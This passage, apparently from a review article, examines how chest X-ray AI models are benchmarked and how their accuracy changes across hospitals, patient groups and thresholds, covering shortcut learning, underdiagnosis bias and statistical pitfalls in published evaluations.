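The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) has built a small benchmark for such models. It consists of X-rays and labels, so it has no answer options to exploit. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers made it. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from the reports of 13,735 previously unpublished studies, and a second language model mapped them to 12 labels, such as pneumothorax and lung nodule. The researchers selected 1,000 studies, and 17 chest radiologists from four countries checked the labels against the images, with three reviewing each study.

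In 619 of the 1,000 studies, the majority did not fully agree with the suggested labels. This is a concern for anyone who relies on labels from reports, and it suggests that the radiologists were not simply approving the suggestions. Wei and colleagues kept only the other 381 studies and chose 200 of them, favouring rare findings and patients with several findings. They released 100, and the RSNA keeps the other 100 to test models itself.

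Because the images are private, a model cannot have memorized the answers, and it can infer much less from a list of labels than from a question with four options. But the benchmark contains no normal X-rays, so it cannot measure how often a model raises a false alarm about a healthy patient, and false alarms were the main weakness in the swap study. Hiatal hernia and enlarged lymph nodes each appear in fewer than ten of the 200 studies. If the private half contains five cases of one of them, missing one case lowers the sensitivity for that finding by 20 points. The radiologists also agreed much less on airspace opacity (kappa 0.48), the most common label, than on most other labels.

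Specialists disagree about how much of a benchmark should be private. A speaker in RSNA's 2026 webinar *Benchmarking AI in Radiology* argued for new, public and reproducible datasets, so that others can check the results. The mirage researchers want private or regularly replaced test sets, because developers train models on much of the public web and old test questions end up in the training data. RSNA's half-and-half split is a compromise. RSNA also plans a larger chest X-ray benchmark, with frontal and lateral views from several centres.

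## What happens to accuracy at another hospital

A private test set stops a model from memorizing the answers, but its images often come from the same hospitals as the training data. To find out how a model performs elsewhere, researchers test it on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data, which is called external validation. Accuracy usually falls, by an amount that depends on how the hospitals differ.

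### Four kinds of difference between hospitals

Researchers call a difference between training and test data a dataset shift. Four kinds matter most for chest X-rays.

| What differs | Example | Effect on AUC | Effect at a fixed threshold | Effect on the share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Sicker people, or children | Falls or rises | Sensitivity and specificity change | Changes |
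| Equipment and view | Portable scanner at the bedside | Often falls a little | Sensitivity or specificity can collapse | Changes |
| Disease frequency alone | A hospital ward or a screening program | None | None | Changes a lot |
| Labelling habits | Counting "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia | The measured value changes, though the model's output does not | Same | Same |

Different equipment can make a threshold useless without changing the AUC. Suppose a model gives three patients with a finding probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and three patients without it 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly. If the scanner at a new hospital produces paler images and every probability halves, the patients are still ranked in the same order and the AUC is still 1, but the highest probability is now 0.4, so the model flags none of them.

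The effect of disease frequency follows from arithmetic. Take a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and 1,000 patients at each of two sites:

| | 30% have the finding | 1% have the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the finding | 300 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 270 | 9 |
| False alarms | 70 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 79% | 8% |

With the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 0.998 to get back to a positive predictive value of 79% at the second site. In practice, the frequency of pneumonia rarely changes alone. A ward where 30% of patients have pneumonia also has sicker patients, more bedside X-rays and perhaps radiologists who mention pneumonia more readily.

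Labelling habits are the easiest difference to overlook because they change the score without changing the model's output. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) isolates this effect by scoring models against labels from several sources. It uses AUC because the share of positive labels varies a lot between sources and AUC doesn't depend on it. Any remaining difference comes from how each source defines a positive case.

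### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known external test of a CheXNet-style model dates from 2018. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and used 158,323 frontal X-rays from three US hospital systems:

- 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the ChestX-ray14 images, of which 1.2% had a pneumonia label;
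- 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, of which 34.2% had one;
- 3,807 from Indiana University, of which 1.0% had one.

The high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai probably has two causes. Most of its X-rays came from portable scanners used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling program for Mount Sinai also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

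The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. No patient at NIH or Mount Sinai appeared in both training and test sets. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
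| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-site model did significantly worse at the other large site than at its own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop. The 95% interval for the NIH model there runs from 0.644 to 0.807.

The loss of accuracy at other hospitals would matter more to a clinic than the AUCs suggest. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each site to catch about 95% of pneumonias, as a screening program might. The model trained at Mount Sinai then cleared 43% of the images without pneumonia at Mount Sinai, 17.5% at NIH and 9% in Indiana. A clinic in Indiana would have had to review the X-rays of more than nine in ten patients.

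The model trained on both sites has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' parts of it. The AUC measures how often a model scores a positive image above a negative one, and many of these pairs in the pooled set consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank those pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital. About nine in ten of the pooled pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, but only about a fifth of the images without pneumonia did. A rule that flags every Mount Sinai image therefore has a sensitivity of roughly 0.92 and a specificity of roughly 0.80. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the mean of the two, here 0.86. The researchers measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind, which did not use the images.

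### How a network recognizes the hospital

A network can identify where a chest X-ray was taken from traces the hospital leaves in the image. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%). One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could identify the source without it. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Scanner settings, image processing and compression could all contribute to these differences between hospitals.

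The same problem exists inside a single hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images later. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could gain accuracy by recognizing the scanner.

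The researchers tested whether a pneumonia model uses the hospital's identity, since being able to recognize the hospital does not prove that it does. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each site. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall, but the share of patients with pneumonia at each site varied between sets. The column for a rule based on the hospital alone is calculated from those shares.

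| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | Model, same two sites | Model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the sites it trained on. As the rates became more unequal, it scored better at those sites but not in Indiana. Its AUC in Indiana even seems to fall, though the intervals are too wide to be sure (0.645 to 0.819 for the middle row and 0.552 to 0.730 for the last).

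This is the most convincing part of the study because patients, scanners and labels came from the same sources in all five sets and mainly the rates differed. In the natural data, the model trained on both sites had the highest AUC in Indiana, 0.815, so the study does not show that pooling hospitals is harmful. However, pooling made that model's internal score a poor predictor of its AUC in Indiana.

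More recent models also carry information about where an image came from. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) froze several image encoders and trained a simple classifier on the output, which could predict which group of folders an X-ray in the Indiana collection belonged to. The folders are not verified hospitals or scanners, so this is weaker evidence than the 2018 result. Methods that removed the source information also reduced accuracy on the medical task, and the method that removed the most source information reduced accuracy the most.

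### COVID-19 detectors and shortcuts that travel

In 2020, many groups trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Positive images were scarce, so developers often took all of them from one new collection and all the negative images from an older one. A model can then score perfectly by telling the two collections apart. Researchers at the University of Washington call this worst-case confounding (Allen School, 2021). The last row of the pneumonia experiment, in which 99% of cases came from one hospital, is nearly the same.

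DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a model representative of dozens of published ones. Because training involves randomness, they audited hundreds of slightly different versions, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. The models were less accurate on new datasets. Methods that trace a prediction back to parts of the image showed that the models relied on confounding features instead of signs of disease.

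DeGrave and colleagues also conclude that external validation alone is not enough, because a shortcut may work at the new hospital too. For example, Oakden-Rayner found chest drains on pneumothorax images. Doctors everywhere use drains, so a model that detects them could pass an external test in any country. Zech and colleagues make the same point about portable scanners, which hospitals generally use for their sickest patients.

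How a dataset is put together seems to matter a lot. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. It reports that sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early open collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This check covers only the shortcuts the researchers thought to look for.

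### How often accuracy falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 peer-reviewed studies that tested a total of 86 diagnostic algorithms on outside data. The algorithms covered all kinds of medical images. Over 80% of them did worse on outside data, and 24% did worse by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the reviewers counted as a substantial drop, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*.

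Those numbers could be off in either direction. Developers who suspect that their model will fail elsewhere may never run or publish the test. But outside data can also be easier. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reports one case in which reviewers thought the external set, a public collection of breast ultrasound images, contained very straightforward examples. Many studies don't include an external test. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019, analyses external results for 77 of them. It found that 98% of the 535 were retrospective and that the median study had 460 patients.

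For chest X-rays, the size of the drop depends heavily on which hospitals are involved. *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* (2019) trained the same type of network separately on four public datasets and tested each network on all four. On Stanford's CheXpert images, the network trained on MIMIC-CXR from Boston had a mean AUC 0.04 lower than the network trained on CheXpert, and the one trained on ChestX-ray14 was 0.12 lower. The Boston and Stanford networks did almost as well on the Spanish PadChest images as the network trained on PadChest, but the PadChest network did poorly on the Boston and Stanford images.

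Labels may explain part of this pattern, since one program labelled both Stanford's CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and another labelled ChestX-ray14. A network trained on ChestX-ray14 would then score lower at Stanford partly because it learned different labelling rules.

*CheXternal* provides evidence that accuracy does not generally fall sharply at another hospital. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested eight models from the CheXpert competition on an external dataset without retraining. None was significantly worse than the radiologists there, and five were significantly better. On smartphone photos of X-rays, all eight lost accuracy, but only three were significantly worse than the radiologists. The models were strong competition entries, so they are not typical, and a small test set can miss a real difference between models and radiologists.

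### Thresholds transfer worse than rankings

Most of the figures so far are AUCs, but a hospital has to use a threshold, and recent results suggest that most of the harm occurs when the hospital applies it.

Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14 and tested both, with the same thresholds, on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. Over the eight findings that NIH and Stanford share, mean AUC fell moderately, from 0.857 to 0.824 for the DenseNet and from 0.844 to 0.803 for the transformer. But the DenseNet's sensitivity for edema fell from 0.424 to 0.008. It detected one of Stanford's 121 edema cases, and the transformer detected none. The DenseNet's AUC for edema was still 0.83. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136.

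Sensitivity can also rise, as the transformer's did for atelectasis, from 0.495 to 0.700 at Stanford. A hospital therefore cannot correct for the move by lowering every threshold a little. The two sites differ in several ways, and the study can't separate their effects. About 2% of the NIH test images show edema, compared with 17% of the Stanford ones, and the NIH labels come from reports. Where Stanford recorded the view, 84% of X-rays were taken from front to back, compared with 38% at NIH.

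*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reports the same pattern over more networks and four datasets. Outside the training dataset, F1 (with thresholds carried over) and the area under the precision-recall curve fell further and more often than AUC. For networks trained on PadChest, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than 0.5 on the Stanford and Boston images. Some of the drop in these two measures is arithmetic, because both depend on how common a finding is. The researchers interpret the drops as a sign that the models' probabilities no longer mean the same thing, which is probably also true.

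Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on local images, but this takes more labelled images than one might expect. If a hospital labels 200 consecutive X-rays and 10% show the finding, it has 20 positive cases. A threshold that catches 18 of them has a measured sensitivity of 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.97. For a finding present in 1% of patients, the sample would contain about two cases.

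Researchers should also test a new threshold on images other than those they used to choose it. Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues (2025) appear to have chosen their thresholds on the test images in *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, a vendor-funded test of a Brazilian triage product at a São Paulo hospital. That would somewhat inflate the reported sensitivity of 0.845 and specificity of 0.861, but not the AUC.

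### Whether models trained on reports travel better

Models trained on reports might cope better with a new hospital, because reports contain much more information than 14 yes-or-no labels and the model doesn't learn the quirks of one labelling program. Tiu and colleagues suggest that this is why CheXzero, which they trained on MIMIC-CXR's X-rays and reports, also worked on X-rays from Spain.

CheXzero was tested on 39,053 PadChest images labelled by radiologists. Of the 57 findings with more than 50 cases, it reached an AUC of at least 0.9 on 6 and at least 0.7 on 38. It scored below 0.7 on the other 19, a third of the total. It was also compared on eight labels with a CheXNet-type network trained on PadChest's own labelled images.

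| Label | Trained on PadChest labels | CheXzero |
|---|---|---|
| Edema | 0.939 | 0.961 |
| Consolidation | 0.840 | 0.871 |
| Atelectasis | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.908 | 0.898 |
| Pneumonia | 0.806 | 0.789 |
| Lesion | 0.707 | 0.651 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.873 | 0.766 |
| No finding | 0.871 | 0.755 |
| Mean of the eight | 0.842 | 0.811 |

CheXzero was ahead on three labels, by at most 0.031, and behind on five. It was furthest behind on pneumothorax and on recognizing a normal X-ray, two of the things a hospital would most want from a triage tool. This is still a good result for a model trained without any Spanish images, since the competing model was trained at the test site.

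But this comparison doesn't show that training on reports helps a model perform well at other hospitals. That would require comparing CheXzero with a label-trained model that was also trained elsewhere and tested in Spain. *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* describes a similar experiment, and the figures for the PadChest network also seem to come from that paper. Its networks trained on labels from Boston and Stanford nearly matched the PadChest network on PadChest images. CheXzero trailed the PadChest network by 0.031. The two research groups probably used different samples of PadChest, so a gap of that size means little, but none of these results favour training on reports.

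PadChest also seems to be a fairly easy dataset to transfer to. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, networks trained on ChestX-ray14 or CheXpert labels transferred better to PadChest than to any other dataset.

Other report-trained models have had mixed results. In the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, the early report-trained model MedKLIP had a zero-shot AUC of 0.879 on CheXpert and 0.629 on PadChest. The PadChest test covers far more findings, many of them rare, so the drop comes from the harder task as well as the new hospital.

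Pretraining on X-rays without any text may help too. Bouaziz and colleagues trained the same small network on NIH labels, starting from two different sets of weights, and tested it at Stanford. With weights learned on ordinary photographs, its AUC was 0.82 when only the final layer was retrained and 0.85 when more of the network was. With weights learned on unlabelled chest X-rays, the AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88, respectively. They no longer have the results of the individual runs, so they make no claim about statistical significance.

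### Two scores for CheXzero on the same dataset

The supplement to that paper also lists a mean AUC of 0.56 for CheXzero over five CheXpert findings, where Tiu and colleagues reported 0.889. An AUC of 0.56 is barely better than guessing, so at least one of the two figures must be misleading.

| | Tiu and colleagues | Bouaziz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC, five findings | 0.889 | 0.56 |
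| Version of the model | Average of ten checkpoints | Not specified |
| Phrases | The finding, and "no" plus the finding | Not specified |
| Image size | 224 × 224 pixels, with padding | 224 × 224 pixels, stretched without padding |
| Correct answers | Majority of five radiologists | Uncertain labels counted as negative |

Each of these differences could lower the score, but the ones with a known size are small. Using the best single checkpoint instead of ten lowered the score by 0.011. Counting uncertain labels as negative lowered Irvin and colleagues' score on atelectasis by about 0.05, the largest drop for any finding, although they changed the training labels, not the test labels. The mention of uncertain labels suggests that the 2026 test used labels taken from reports, which are noisier than a vote among radiologists. Thresholds can't explain the lower score because AUC doesn't use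 one. Badly chosen phrases or the wrong model weights could have a larger effect.

Another table in the same supplement suggests a more basic problem. The 13 other networks it lists have mean AUCs of 0.483 to 0.514 across 14 CheXpert labels, about what guessing would give. Even for pleural effusion, one of the easiest findings, none exceeds 0.564. One of the 13, a ResNet-18, has a mean of 0.514, but the same type of network reaches 0.82 to 0.88 on CheXpert in the main part of the paper. CXR-CLIP, another report-trained model, gets 0.58 in the same test as CheXzero, even though some published versions of it had trained on CheXpert. The most likely explanation is a fault in this part of the evaluation, such as labels that do not line up with their images. If so, the 0.56 is very weak evidence about CheXzero's accuracy.

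Bouaziz and colleagues present the number only as context and base no conclusion on it. They also disclose that records are missing for some of their runs. The risk is that someone copies the number into a table in another paper, next to scores from quite different tests.

Like CheXzero, GLoRIA has two very different published scores on CheXpert. Researchers also handle CheXpert's uncertain labels differently. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026), which compares CheXzero with five other models on pneumonia, drops the uncertain labels, while the test that gave 0.56 counts them as negative.

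A published AUC therefore depends on the phrases, image processing, labels and test images as well as the model. Two models are comparable only if one group ran both on the same images. Even then, a reader should check whether the group could reproduce the score each model's developers published. A large unexplained gap usually means something went wrong in either the group's test or the developers' test.

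### From adults to children

Testing on children is an extreme case of a change in patients. Their chests have different proportions, they get different diseases, and most public collections consist of adult X-rays. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, trained eight models on adult X-rays from the Vietnamese VinDr-CXR dataset and tested them on held-out adults and on PediCXR, a dataset of children's X-rays. The five labels were no finding, pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumor and other diseases. The table gives the mean AUC for five of the models when the researchers kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a final classifier.

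| Model | Pretrained on | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays without text | 0.923 | 0.792 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.920 | 0.793 |
| BiomedCLIP | Figures and captions from scientific articles | 0.854 | 0.750 |
| DenseNet-121 | Labelled photographs | 0.776 | 0.561 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 0.807 | 0.392 |

All eight models lost more than 0.10 in AUC on children, however much of the network the researchers retrained on adults. Retraining the whole network raised the average AUC on children from 0.607 to 0.690, but lowered it for MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP. RAD-DINO stayed near 0.79 either way. The eight models did not include CheXzero. The results don't clearly show whether learning from reports helps, because MedCLIP learned from text and did as well as RAD-DINO, while BioViL-T learned from reports and did worst.

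BioViL-T's 0.392 is below 0.5, so on average it gave children with a given label lower scores than children without it. This reversal more likely comes from a few rare labels than from anything general about children, and the researchers warn that some labels have few positive cases. Again, performance at a fixed threshold fell more than ranking did. RAD-DINO's F1 at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.57 in adults to 0.24 in children, though part of that drop comes from the different disease rates.

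Inácio and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate age from other differences between the two datasets. The labelling also differs, since an adult training image counted as positive if any one of three radiologists reported the disease, while a single radiologist labelled each child's image. Earlier work they cite found a similar drop for pneumonia, from 0.95 in adults to 0.82 in children. Some of the loss seems to be recoverable without more labelling, as another group raised the AUC on children from 0.893 to 0.963 by adapting the model to unlabelled children's X-rays.

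### Whether a heatmap warns of errors

Many products show a heatmap, or saliency map, of the parts of the image that contributed most to a prediction. The hope is that a doctor at a new hospital will notice when the model relies on the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps give this warning. Between 47% and 66% of their models' alarms were false, depending on the model and site, so there were many errors to detect.

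They measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. A value of 1 means the map is spread evenly over the whole image, and higher values mean more concentration. For the DenseNet, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for both correct and false alarms. They then compared this measure with the model's confidence, defined as how far its output was above the threshold.

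| How well it separates correct from false alarms (AUC) | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet, heatmap concentration | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |

Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based error detector, with the combination fitted at NIH, improved the detector by at most 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi it made the DenseNet's detector worse by 0.023. At NIH, alarms with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, other things being equal, but in Hanoi they were more often right, so the rule learned at NIH was wrong for Hanoi. Two other ways of producing heatmaps gave similar results.

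A confident false alarm comes from something in the image that resembles the disease, usually in the chest. The measure covers only whether the map falls on the chest, while a radiologist could also judge whether it falls on the right spot. The maps were not very good at that either. For the DenseNet, the map's peak lay inside the area that radiologists had outlined in 57.5% of the Stanford findings, compared with 88.8% when other radiologists marked the spot. The researchers did not run a reader study, so it is still unknown how much a radiologist would gain from the maps.

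Confidence was a modest but useful sign of whether an alarm was correct. Keeping the more confident half of the DenseNet's alarms in Hanoi cut the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps cut it to 50.3%. Either filter discards half the alarms, including many correct ones. If a hospital has some labelled cases of its own, Chapagai and colleagues would use them to reset the thresholds and confidence scores before trying to calibrate a check based on heatmaps.

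## Patients and findings for which the average score misleads

A model's mistakes can be concentrated in one kind of patient, even at the hospital where it was trained. Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with a pneumothorax, where 80 already have a chest drain and the other 20 are untreated.

| Reader | Detected, of 80 with a drain | Detected, of 20 without | Detected, of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
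| Model | 76 | 4 | 80% |
| Radiologist | 64 | 16 | 80% |

If the model and the radiologist also have the same number of false positives, their F1 and MCC are identical. But the model misses 16 of the 20 patients who still need treatment, while the radiologist misses four.

### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied this problem. A label such as "fracture" covers several kinds of case that look different and matter differently to the patient. If the dataset does not record the kinds, the large and easy ones dominate the score. They describe three ways to look for a weak subgroup:

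- An expert lists the kinds in advance and labels the test set accordingly. This misses any kind the expert did not think of.
- A radiologist looks through the model's errors for a pattern. This takes less work but can miss rare kinds.
- A clustering program groups the test images by the network's internal features, and a person inspects the groups with the most errors.

They used the first method on a model for hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. The model missed 1.9% of all fractures but 10% of subtle ones (sensitivities of 0.981 and 0.900). Another model, which sorted arm X-rays into normal and abnormal, had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for worn joints. The researchers think its weaker performance on worn joints is unlikely to harm anyone.

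An average over several findings can hide poor performance on one of them, just as an average over nodules of all sizes hides the fact that commercial tools often miss small ones. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models using both images and text can fail badly on a particular finding. The study repeated its main test on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax, to avoid relying on labels taken from reports.

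### How a chest drain becomes a shortcut

Oakden-Rayner noticed that many pneumothorax images in ChestX-ray14 show a chest drain. To measure how drains affect a model's performance, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reviewed the errors of a public reproduction of CheXNet and found that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. A radiologist then marked which test images showed a drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one.

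| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The shortcut arises from ordinary care. A doctor finds a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), inserts a tube and orders follow-up X-rays. The reports on those X-rays still mention the pneumothorax, so the labelling program marks them positive. The edge of a collapsed lung is a faint line and the tube is easy to see, so a network can learn to rely on the tube.

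The three AUCs are not quite consistent. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87. The comparison images or the labels probably differed, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The gap in correct alarms may also exist partly because pneumothorax is probably more common among patients with a drain. But the clustering program found the same pattern without any information about drains. In the cluster where the model made few errors, 84% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 17% in the cluster where it made many.

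Drains can also make a model appear biased against one sex. Earlier work had found a gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection, and the two sexes have drains at different rates in the datasets. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested a model on CheXpert images and found a significant gap with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not after balancing the test set so that drains were equally common in men and women (p > 0.1). The paper concludes that the model's use of drains as a shortcut causes a large part of the gap, though a non-significant result does not prove that none remains.

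Clustering a network's internal features will not find every shortcut. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how the scanner made the image. The features may therefore not separate the images on which such variation causes errors.

### Underdiagnosis in groups of patients

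Hospitals record age and sex, and some datasets include race, so researchers can compare a model's errors across these groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) focuses on underdiagnosis, which means declaring an ill patient healthy. This is a serious error in a triage tool because the patient goes to the back of the queue.

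For a single finding, the underdiagnosis disparity between two groups is the difference in the share of cases the model misses. For the label "no finding", it is the difference in the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CheXpert. Its sensitivity for pleural effusion was 0.77 in White patients and 0.71 in Black patients, so it missed 23% of effusions in White patients and 29% in Black patients, a disparity of 6 percentage points.

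Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the same type of network as CheXNet on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and all three combined. On MIMIC-CXR, the network wrongly cleared women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) more often than others. Patients who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women, were often wrongly cleared at even higher rates. The pattern by age and sex was similar on CheXpert and the combined data. On ChestX-ray14, the network wrongly cleared men and patients over 80 most often, but the figure for patients over 80 is based on 37 images.

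The model also wrongly reported disease less often in healthy patients from the same groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random noise would raise both kinds of error, so the model must be selectively labeling patients in these groups as healthy.

### CheXzero and three radiologists, group by group

Yang and colleagues (*Science Advances*, March 2025) tested whether training without labels avoids some of these biases. They found gaps in CheXzero, the main model they tested, and similar ones in KAD, which was also trained on reports. The images came from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, PadChest and VinDr-CXR.

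The comparison with radiologists used 666 CheXpert test images that three board-certified radiologists had read. CheXzero's AUC was 0.917 for enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central chest, which holds the heart and large vessels), 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity, which was comparable to the radiologists or better. But on all three findings, CheXzero had larger disparities in underdiagnosis than the radiologists did on average. This was true between women and men, between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, and between Black and White patients. The gap between White men and Black women was the most pronounced.

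The groups in this comparison are small. About 5% of CheXpert's images show Black patients and 2.6% show Black women. If the 666-image test set has the same mix, it contains about 36 images of Black patients and 17 of Black women. Roughly a third of Black patients' images in CheXpert have an effusion label, so about six of those 17 images would show an effusion. One more or one fewer missed case would change the share of effusions missed in Black women by 17 percentage points. The 666 images also come from at most 500 patients, so some are repeat views of the same chest.

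The results on PadChest have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings and report a gap of 100 points between age groups for tracheostomy tubes, which are breathing tubes placed through the neck, so the model must have detected every tube in one group and none in the other. There were only 163 cases, and patients aged 18 to 40 make up 9% of the dataset, so the younger group may have had only about 14. Missing a tube is also different from missing a disease, because the doctors already know the tube is there.

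For multiple nodules, the reported gap between women and men is 24.1 points, with a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. That interval is too narrow for 102 cases. Even if the cases were split evenly between the sexes, it would have to extend at least 12 points in each direction.

MIMIC-CXR is large enough to avoid this problem. On its images, CheXzero wrongly cleared women, younger patients and Black patients more often, and the rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. However, the group sizes that Yang and colleagues report match the whole collection, including the images CheXzero trained on, and the labels come from radiology reports.

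### What a p-value of 10⁻¹³¹ measures

Yang and colleagues report that CheXzero's gap between women and men for enlarged cardiomediastinum was larger than the radiologists' (p = 1.28 × 10⁻¹³¹). A p-value that small is implausible for a study of 666 images. Even if every image showed the finding and half were of women, an ordinary test of the gap would reach 10⁻¹³¹ only if the model missed almost every case in one sex and almost none in the other, which a model with an AUC of 0.917 does not do.

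The likely explanation is that the test compared bootstrap resamples instead of patients. The researchers computed the disparity in each of 1,000 resamples, then used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether the values in one list tend to be larger than those in another. The paper does not state which values went into the test. But a figure caption in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author, describes 1,000 bootstrap samples and reports rank-sum p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷.

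The resamples all come from the same images, so drawing more of them adds no evidence about patients, but a rank-sum test treats each one as a new observation. With 100 resamples per list, the same difference would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, and with 10,000 it would be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

If each list did contain 1,000 resamples, the published p-values can be converted into a more useful number, the chance that a random resample of the model's gap is larger than a random resample of the radiologists' gap.

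| Groups compared | Published p-value | Model's gap is larger in (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 81% of pairs |
| Over 80 and 18 to 40 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰³ | 78% of pairs |
| White and Black | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹³ | 76% of pairs |
| White men and Black women | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰⁶ | 90% of pairs |

An 81% chance corresponds roughly to a one-sided p-value of 0.19, which is weak evidence. A test that accounted for the model and radiologists reading the same images might give a stronger result.

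The usual bootstrap p-value avoids the problem. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019), which compares tests for search engines, describes it as the share of resamples whose difference is at least as large as the one in the real data, after shifting the resamples so that their average difference is zero. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest value above zero is 0.001.

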